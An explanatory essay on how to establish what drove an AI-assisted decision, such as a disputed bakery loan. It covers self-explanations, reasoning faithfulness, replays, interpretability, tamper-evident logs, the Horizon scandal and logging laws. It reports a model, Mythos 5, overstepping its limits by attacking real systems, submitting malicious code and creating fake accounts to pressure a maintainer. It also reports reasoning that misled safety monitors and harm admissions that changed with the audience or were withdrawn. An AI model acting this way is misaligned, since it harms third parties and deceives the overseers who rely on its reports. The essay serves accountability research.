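Before rerunning the bank's system, the person reviewing the bakery's rejection could ask it why it scored the application 81. If the system uses a language model, it will probably answer clearly and confidently, but that answer is the weakest evidence the AI can provide. Reasoning that the model wrote before the decision is somewhat stronger evidence. Replays can show which facts the output depended on, and the model's internal computation can sometimes show how the model used them.

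### Explanations given afterwards

When someone asks a language model why it made a decision, it writes new text based on the earlier conversation, the decision and the question, because it has no stored reason to look up. It processes the earlier text again, so some traces of the original computation may be available to it, but nothing ensures that its answer depends on them. It could also read the file and guess, as an outsider would. People do this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

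*BELLS-O* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which researchers asked a language model to explain a single decision in seven separate copies of the conversation, framing the question differently each time. The explanations followed the framing, though they should have roughly agreed if the model had been retrieving one stable cause. When told that the decision was wrong, the model gave explanations that had not come up under friendlier questions. So if the baker's lawyer asks why the system overlooked the summer income and the developer asks what made the application risky, each may get an answer that helps their case. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote its "confession" in reply to a question of this kind.

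The answer can also depend on who the model is told will read it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, a model called Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic later returned to many points in the record and asked the model whether its actions might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, but in 27 per cent when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

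Researchers disagree about whether models have any special access to their own workings, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and their results suggested that it had information an observer of that behaviour lacked. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves can describe their current behaviour better than the behaviour their training examples described. In related research, models explain their own internal states better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this may not be introspection in the psychological sense, because a model needs no translation to read its own internals. A reviewer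 doesn't need to settle the disagreement. Explanations that a developer had tested and found accurate would be useful whatever the mechanism, but a bank can't assume that its system has passed such a test.

Models can also judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026).

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents also claim more credit than blame. Players chose one of nine locations, and the farther ones offered a larger reward but a greater risk of capture by a predator. In rounds with a partner, the pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each player then divided the credit for a reward, or the blame for a capture, between the two of them on a scale from 0 to 1. The 764 humans, who had played in an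 earlier experiment, gave themselves 0.081 more credit than blame on average. The 800 agents, all running the language model Llama-3.3-70B, gave themselves 0.031 more.

This experiment has a benchmark that most studies of self-serving attribution lack, because both partners divided the same outcomes and their true shares of each outcome must add up to 1. If one partner deserves more credit than blame, the other deserves less credit than blame by the same amount, so the difference should average zero over all pairs. The humans' 0.081 and the agents' 0.031 are therefore errors in their own favour, although the agents' error is small.

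The agents also reacted to failure differently from people. People gave more weight to who had chosen the riskier location after a capture than after a reward, so cautious players shifted blame onto bold ones. The agents gave that choice less weight after a capture. Humans played only with humans and agents only with agents, so the experiment does not show how an AI would divide blame with a loan officer. Okada and colleagues also caution against relying on such reports for oversight, because the agents' answers had little connection with how they had adjusted to their partners.

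### Reasoning written before the act

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Because this text predates the outcome, it cannot be an excuse for a bad one, but it can still leave out what drove the decision.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They give the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an early version from 2023, in which the correct answer to every example question was the first option. Models picked up the pattern but generally gave other reasons for their answers. By 2025, researchers were testing models trained to reason at length, and in most cases these did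 not mention the hints they had used.

More recent figures show better disclosure in the reasoning but worse disclosure in the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, but the final answer in only 33 per cent. In 55 per cent, only the reasoning mentioned it, and in 12 per cent neither did. A bank that saved the answers and discarded the reasoning would therefore lose the only mention of the deciding factor in more than half of such cases.

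The 88 per cent is probably too high, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which AI judges decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model fails if it mentions the hint only to dismiss it and then gives the hinted answer anyway.

During an incident involving Mythos 5, a more capable model, its reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real about 1 per cent of the time. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and otherwise ignored the question. So the model could identify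 the evidence correctly, but its reasoning during the task did not show this.

That reasoning misled its readers. In July, Anthropic said publicly that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements. It also tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake.

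### Replays with one fact changed

A replay does not depend on the model's explanation of its own decision. The log of the bakery's rejection shows that the business-type field was blank. The reviewer could run the same version of the system on the same monthly totals, with "bakery, seasonal" in that field. If the score fell from 81 to 55, the blank field would pass the counterfactual test, provided the officer would have followed the lower score too. If the score stayed at 81, the reviewer would have to look for the fault elsewhere, perhaps in the model or the rest of the data.

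A conventional scoring model always gives the same score for the same inputs, so one run of each version is enough. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different decision, so a single replay that ends in approval of the loan shows only that approval was possible.

The original record has the same weakness because it also covers only one run. In another incident Anthropic assessed, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran it from points in the record, it continued the attack in most runs. Someone with only the log would have credited the model with restraint, when it may have stopped by chance.

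The number of replays a reviewer needs depends on the size of the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of statistical significance, the numbers are roughly:

| Rejection rate without the change | Rejection rate with the change | Replays needed of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 39 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 90% | 80% | 199 |

A set of replays with no misbehaviour does not rule it out. A system that misbehaves in 11 per cent of runs will still produce 25 clean runs in a row about one time in twenty. More replays from the same moment do not always help, because they share the same history and tend to come out alike, as Anthropic notes about its own questions to Mythos 5. Many runs from the bakery's file can show how the system treats the bakery, but the reviewer would need other files to find out how it treats seasonal businesses.

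Replays also require the original model, but the developer may have retired it, or changed the instructions or filters around it without changing its name. A year after the rejection, the reviewer might have access only to a newer version, so a replay would test a system that never saw the bakery's application. A replay can also differ from the original if the system consulted a web page that has since changed. A sensible first step is to replay the case several times with nothing changed. If the original result almost never comes back, either it was a rare one or the replay differs from the original in some way the reviewer has missed.

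### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it was running cybersecurity tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, conditions that its *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

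The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the only problem was that it had the facts wrong, correcting them should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in October. They went back to the moment before the model submitted the code and added to its summary of the work so far up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16, with a simulator in place of the internet.

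The additions did not lower the rate of attack. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, which would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 89 per cent. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about the situation with only about four additions in place, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed, though for some the mismatch depended on the wording of the question. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack.

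A model's answer about harm is therefore poor evidence of what it will do. The excuse that Mythos 5 misunderstood the situation also fails the counterfactual test, at least from that point in the run. But when the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

In replays of its own incident, Anthropic found a similar gap between words and conduct, but also found that a single line could stop the model:

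| Incident | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's | Up to 16 indications that the target was a real person | No fall in the attack rate |
| UK institute's | All 16, and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 replays continued |
| Anthropic's | Signs that the internet was real | The model said this might be so in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but took the harmful step about as often (45%) |
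| Anthropic's | One unmistakable line saying that the target was on the public internet | No replay continued by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Anthropic's | A reminder of the limits, immediately before the next step | 90% stopped |
| Anthropic's | The same reminder, three steps earlier | 40% stopped |

The two sets of replays seem to conflict on whether plain facts can stop Mythos 5. The last two rows suggest this may be because a statement has less effect as the model adds more of its own work after it. Järviniemi and colleagues put their additions into a summary and then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, whereas Anthropic put its line right before the decision. The incidents and the wording also differed, so this is only a likely explanation. Still, it gives investigators a reason to record where in the input a warning appeared, as well as whether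 it was there.

The UK replays have other limits. They began after the model had taken some steps against the maintainer, so they can't show what it would have done if it had known the facts from the start. In every replay, the researchers replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones, so none reproduced the original exactly. They also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

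Putting different models in the same situation can test how much the developer's product mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none, so the situation alone evidently does not produce the attack. How much credit the developers of the better-behaved models deserve is harder to judge, because the newer Claude models more often recognised the scenario as a test of their conduct. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

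### Evidence from inside the model

A language model turns each word or part of a word it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Three kinds of method could help with a disputed decision.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They might collect activations from files on seasonal and steady businesses, train the probe to tell them apart, and then apply it to the bakery's file. A positive result would indicate that the model contained information about seasonality, but not that the score depended on it. Researchers can measure a probe's error rates on labelled files it has not seen, but the rates may be higher on other types of file. Even with a good probe, most alarms can be false when the feature it detects is rare. Suppose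 1 per cent of files have some feature, and a probe detects 95 per cent of those but gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 files, it will give 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 16 per cent of its alarms will be right.

An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal features contributed to one particular output, and how those features affected each other. A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to something recognisable. For the bakery, the graph might link the low winter totals to a feature for unstable income, and that feature to the high score. Researchers usually build these graphs from a simplified copy of the model, which can omit part of the real computation or add steps that the original does not take. The graphs have no general error rate. An investigator should at least ask how closely the copy reproduces the original's output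 on the file in question, and treat the graph as a hypothesis to test.

Researchers can directly test whether a feature affects the score by weakening or strengthening the feature and letting the model finish its computation. This intervention is a counterfactual test carried out inside the model. If weakening the feature for unstable income lowers the score from 81 to 60, the feature was helping to raise it. The main risk is that a large artificial change can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the feature's meaning, so researchers also need to make changes of the same size to unrelated features. If 30 out of 100 such changes also bring the score below 70, the original finding is weak.

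Anthropic used two other interpretability tools in its assessment. One describes activations in ordinary sentences, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles the activations that usually come before a given word. The first can produce false descriptions and the second gives only single-word scores, so the researchers gave more weight to findings that both tools supported. These findings weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. In an earlier summary of its tests, Anthropic stated a related finding more firmly, writing that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions, its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive.

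Researchers have the most experience interpreting a model's reasoning and answers, so Anthropic still trusts these more than replays or interpretability. That is a fair reason for caution about the newer methods. But the model's own text misled the company in July, and a well-run replay seems a better guide to what a decision depended on.

To apply any of these methods later, investigators need the exact model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the settings and software that ran it. They also need everything the model received, including hidden instructions and search results, and everything it wrote, including its reasoning. With all of this, they can recompute the activations, at least very closely, so the activations usually don't need to be stored. Storing them would take a lot of space. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers for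 every token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per number, that comes to about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a file of 1,000 tokens.

### Why internals cannot show who had control

Suppose an intervention shows that the quiet winter months drove the bakery's score. That finding would help the baker show that the system misread the accounts, and would help the developer find the fault. It would not show that the AI, rather than the loan officer, controlled the decision.

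The bank could have used the same score to advise the officer, to prepare a rejection for her approval, or to issue one automatically. If the model received the same inputs, its internal computation would be identical in all three cases, but the officer's control would range from considerable to none. The difference must therefore lie outside the model, in the permissions, the screen, the time available and the officer's authority to refuse.

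Internals also can't show what a user intended or knew when she shaped the input. If the officer had typed "this one looks shaky" before asking for a score, an intervention might show that her remark raised the score from 65 to 81, which would make her a cause of the recommendation she later blamed. It would not show whether she meant to steer the system or knew that a casual remark could affect the score.

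In the UK incident, a complete account of Mythos 5's internals might explain why it treated a real maintainer as part of the exercise, but it would not show who at the institute decided to leave internet access on or what they knew of the risk. That decision mattered as much to the outcome as anything in the model. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

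## Who keeps the records, who may see them and how tampering shows

The bank holds nearly all of the evidence about the bakery's rejection, including the event log, the history of the cut-off and the emails about the developer's manual. It may have to compensate the baker if these records show that its officers had no time to check files. The officer would lose access to the records on the day she left her job, and the baker never had any access. A reviewer who relies on the log has to ask whether the bank could have changed it and whether the bank has handed over all of it.

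### The Horizon case

In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of people largely because of records that their accuser controlled. Most were subpostmasters, who run local Post Office branches under contract. From 1999, the branches used Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and withdrawal at the counter and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the till held less, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt, and often as theft or fraud.

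Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In 2015, a subpostmaster was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen failed to move on. The subpostmaster pressed the key repeatedly, and Horizon counted the same £8,000 four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also add transactions to a branch's accounts remotely, and in the older version of Horizon some of these could appear under the subpostmaster's user name. The Post Office denied for years that anyone could add transactions remotely.

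English law made the records hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) recounts that Parliament dropped this requirement on the Law Commission's advice. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so a defendant who disputes its records needs evidence of a fault. Fujitsu kept the list of Horizon's known errors, and in the many prosecutions it brought itself, the Post Office decided what to disclose to the defence.

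Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her 2010 trial. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told courts about bugs he knew of. Weeks later, the barrister warned the Post Office against destroying evidence, after hearing that someone had ordered staff to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults.

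The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That increase was a reason to suspect the new software. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports that many subpostmasters went to prison or lost their homes, and that at least seven people killed themselves.

Courts began to overturn the convictions after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Fujitsu's log of known errors was important evidence, and the Post Office had at first resisted handing it over. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the others on 24 May 2024. The Act left out about 100 people whom the government's benefits department had prosecuted. In July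 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported complaints that the department was reviewing those cases too slowly.

The presumption has outlasted the scandal. In January 2025, the government opened a consultation on changing it, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). One idea was to treat ordinary digital evidence, such as text messages, differently from software-generated evidence. The government also worried that making prosecutors prove that every device works could delay trials, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. The government's website still listed no outcome after the ministers who launched it had left office in 2026.

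Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and points out that a bug in the courts' own software caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear. Changing the presumption would help people like Misra, because the prosecutor would have to show that the system was reliable, but it would not by itself make the prosecutor hand over the error log.

English courts would also presume that an AI system's log was accurate unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Suppose an English bank prosecuted a loan officer for fraud, and its log showed that she had an applicant's accounts open for 35 seconds. If the timer was faulty, she would have to find evidence of the fault in the bank's own records.

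### Making tampering visible

A hash, the short code that changes when a file changes, can protect a whole log if each entry's hash also depends on the one before. This arrangement is called a hash chain, and it works as follows:

1. The software writes an entry.
2. It computes a hash from the entry together with the previous entry's hash, and stores the result.
3. At set times, it sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, who notes when it arrived.
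4. To check the log later, anyone with a copy recomputes every hash in order and compares the result with the outsider's.

Three entries from the bakery's log show how this works. Real hashes are long, so this example uses a simple rule that multiplies the previous code by 3, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown: 81 | 3 × 0 + 81 = 81 | 81 |
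| Accounts open for 35 seconds | 3 × 81 + 35 = 278 | 78 |
| Rejected after 240 seconds | 3 × 78 + 240 = 474 | 74 |

The bank files the code 74 with its auditor. Someone at the bank later changes 35 seconds to 5 to make the officer look careless, which changes the second code to 48 and the third to 84. The bank can replace the codes in its own copy to make it look consistent, but the auditor still has 74.

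This rule is too simple for real use, because the forger could also change 240 seconds to 230 and get back to 74. With a proper hash function such as SHA-256, no one has publicly shown a practical way to find a different set of entries that ends in the same hash. The auditor can hold the code without seeing the baker's accounts.

The chain protects only what was in it when the auditor received the code. If a manager phoned the officer to tell her to clear her queue and nobody logged the call, the chain will show no gap. If the software wrongly recorded 5 seconds, the chain will preserve that error. And if the bank sends the auditor a code only at midnight, it has almost ten hours after the officer's decision at 14:06 to rewrite the day's log and compute a new chain.

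Horizon had some protection of this kind. Fujitsu stored checksums, which are similar codes, with its audit files and told courts about them in witness statements. The checksums could show that a stored file had not changed, but not that its figures had been right. A hash chain would not have exposed a transaction that Fujitsu added under a subpostmaster's name either, because the new entry would have joined the chain like any other.

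Organisations can reduce these weaknesses. Lodging a code every minute leaves little time to rewrite the record. If each officer signs her entries with a key that only she holds, nobody else can add entries in her name. A second log, kept by a party with different interests, can reveal events that the first omits, as the cloud provider's could in the PocketOS case. The best protection against false entries may be to give people a copy at the time, while they remember enough to object.

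### Who has a legal duty to log or report

The main rules on AI logs and incidents apply to different parties, and some are not in force yet.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Developers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic event logging | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | The same developers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
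| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell the developer and the authorities about serious incidents | The same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, but with little effect yet |
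| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most powerful models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Makers of cars with automated lane-keeping | Fit a recorder for handovers between car and driver | January 2021 |

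The EU's logging rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives both new start dates.

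The amended *Article 113* does not postpone Article 73. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so regulators will probably have little to enforce until December 2027. After a serious incident, Article 73 also requires a developer to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

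The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The Act covers credit assessments of individuals, so it might protect a European baker who borrowed in her own name but not one who borrowed through a company.

Even then, the required log could leave out most of what the officer's case depends on. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification. A bank could comply by logging the score and the system's faults without recording the officer's screen or her queue of files. The six-month minimum is also short for lending, since the reviewer found the bakery mistake after a year, but banks must keep these logs with their other regulated records, often for longer. In the United States, Regulation B, a federal lending rule, requires lenders to keep a business's application and the information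 used to assess it for 12 months after telling the applicant the result. A bank could therefore lawfully discard the bakery's file about when the reviewer asked for it.

The two state laws concern catastrophes, so they don't cover a wrongly refused loan. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) sets out California's deadlines. New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the state's law closer to California's, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York kept its shorter deadline, however, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

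According to IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk, a New York report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements without disclosing a log or naming who approved anything. Members of the public will also be able to file reports, so users can put their own version on record. But they can't sue under the Act, and *From Transparency to Oversight*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, says the Act does not separately regulate deployers or ordinary users. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, so an outsider may never see what a developer wrote.

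Of these rules, only UN Regulation 157 clearly requires a record of the user's side. The car must record when the system was switched on, and whether the driver switched it off with the button or by steering, braking or accelerating. It must also record when and why the system asked the driver to take over, along with emergency manoeuvres, collisions and serious failures. Each entry includes the software version and a time accurate to a second. If investigators recover the data after a crash, they can tell whether the driver or the system had control, but not whether the driver understood a warning. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation binds carmakers only in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States.

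### How outsiders get access

A baker who sues can ask the court to make the bank disclose its records. If the bank has lost them, the penalty depends on when and why. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) applies if a party that expected a lawsuit lost electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information.

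A bank that routinely deletes logs after six months, before anyone complains, therefore risks little under this rule. The rule also penalizes losing records but not failing to create them, so a cautious lawyer might advise the bank to log less. Logging duties such as the one in Article 12 matter partly because they remove that option.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter with developers. It treats software as a product and is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defendant refuses to disclose evidence when ordered to by a court, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The directive would have fitted many of the disclosure problems in the Horizon case, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not help someone whose only loss was being refused a loan.

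Another approach is to let a trusted outsider read the records and publish conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

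The terms differ in what a company can remove from a report and what the assessor can then tell readers:

| Arrangement | What the company may remove | What the assessor may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of several companies, February to March 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentioned removals explicitly only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
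| METR at Anthropic, as announced in October | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whether METR considers the removals justified |
| METR's report on Anthropic's AI research, November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions |

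The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the October terms, under which Anthropic cannot veto publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence was confidential and could help other developers move faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked to see the full version, Anthropic's Pip White refused on 4 December but accepted that the removals make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial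 Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for not publishing something is not a reason for keeping it from a committee that can read it in private (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). That seems right if the committee can keep the report confidential.

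Critics objected to limits on what assessors at OpenAI could see. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve the company before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

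Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. The restrictions on messages and conversations are a serious obstacle to working out who made a decision, because a log shows who changed a setting, but people often give the reason in a chat.

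These agreements are about the safety of the developers' models, and none gives a user in a dispute the right to ask for an investigation. They are also short. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of six weeks. But a bank could use a similar arrangement for disputed loans, with an outside examiner who reads the whole file. The bank could let the examiner tell the baker and the officer what it had removed.

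### The case against keeping more

A log detailed enough to clear the officer could also be used to discipline her, because it shows when she was active, how quickly she worked and how often she disagreed with the machine. In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance. It was associated with slightly more stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored them more openly and less intrusively, which is a reason to tell officers exactly what the log records. Article 26 will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work.

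Customers lose privacy too. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered it to give 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to the newspapers suing it. The sample was much smaller than the full set, but the people who wrote the conversations had no part in the case.

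Deleting records early protects both groups but destroys the evidence for any complaint that arrives late. If the log uses a hash chain that links only the hashes of entries and stores their contents separately, the bank can erase the baker's accounts after a fixed period and still prove that it has not changed the remaining entries. It should mix a random number into each hash and erase that number along with the contents. Otherwise someone could work out short contents, such as a score between 0 and 100, by trying every possibility. A complaint should stop the deletion, as a lawsuit does under Rule 37(e).

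Records can also stay sealed unless there is a dispute, as cockpit voice recordings do under US law. Accident investigators may not publish the audio, and a party to a lawsuit can obtain it only if a judge has listened in private and decided that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. Pilots have worked under such rules for decades, which suggests that people can accept constant recording when they know who can listen. But nobody has compared sealed with unsealed recordings, and pilots have strong unions to defend the rules, which loan officers often lack.

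The objection about trade secrets supports sealing the developer's weights and training data but not the bank's event log. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help a competitor. In the bakery dispute, though, the reviewer mostly needs to know who set the cut-off, what the screen showed and how many files were waiting, and none of this would reveal how the model works.

The cost of keeping records depends on what an organisation stores. At about 200 bytes an entry, the bakery's eight-line log takes up less than two kilobytes, and a million loan logs of that size would fit on a memory stick. Screenshots and stored copies of a model take far more space, and paying people to review the logs costs even more. Poor access to records is expensive too. In 2007, the Post Office won a claim against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster, for a shortfall of about £26,000, and the court ordered him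 to pay £321,000 in costs. Horizon's data were the main evidence against him, and he had no lawyer at the trial.

The last objection is that people stop reporting mistakes when they can be punished for it. Aviation has the best evidence that protection from punishment helps. The US aviation regulator started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

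Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported incidents. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it. The same law made reporting compulsory and failure to report punishable, so protection cannot explain the whole increase, and the increase does not show that accidents fell. But it is so large that fear had probably kept controllers from reporting many earlier incidents.

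A bank could protect an officer's report of a mistake without protecting everything the report describes. It could promise not to use the report to discipline her, while leaving the baker free to use the log in a claim against the bank. If the log would reveal the mistake anyway, she has another reason to report it early. The promise would have to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, as it does in aviation, and someone other than her manager would have to receive the report.

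## Disputes in which records were set against people's accounts

In five well-documented disputes, drivers, companies or commentators gave their accounts before the full record came out. The record usually showed that somebody had been wrong about what happened, but people kept arguing about who was responsible. A record can also be less accurate than a person's account. In the Horizon case, the subpostmasters were right to dispute the accounting system's figures.

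### Drivers who said they had braked

Around 2010, many Toyota owners told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that their cars had sped up by themselves. Most of these incidents began when the car was stopped or moving very slowly, and owners often said the brakes had not worked.

For NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), inspectors checked such accounts against event data recorders, which store the last few seconds before a crash. Toyota's recorders kept the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the brake-light switch was on. The inspectors examined 58 incidents:

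| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
| A floor mat had trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| The driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |

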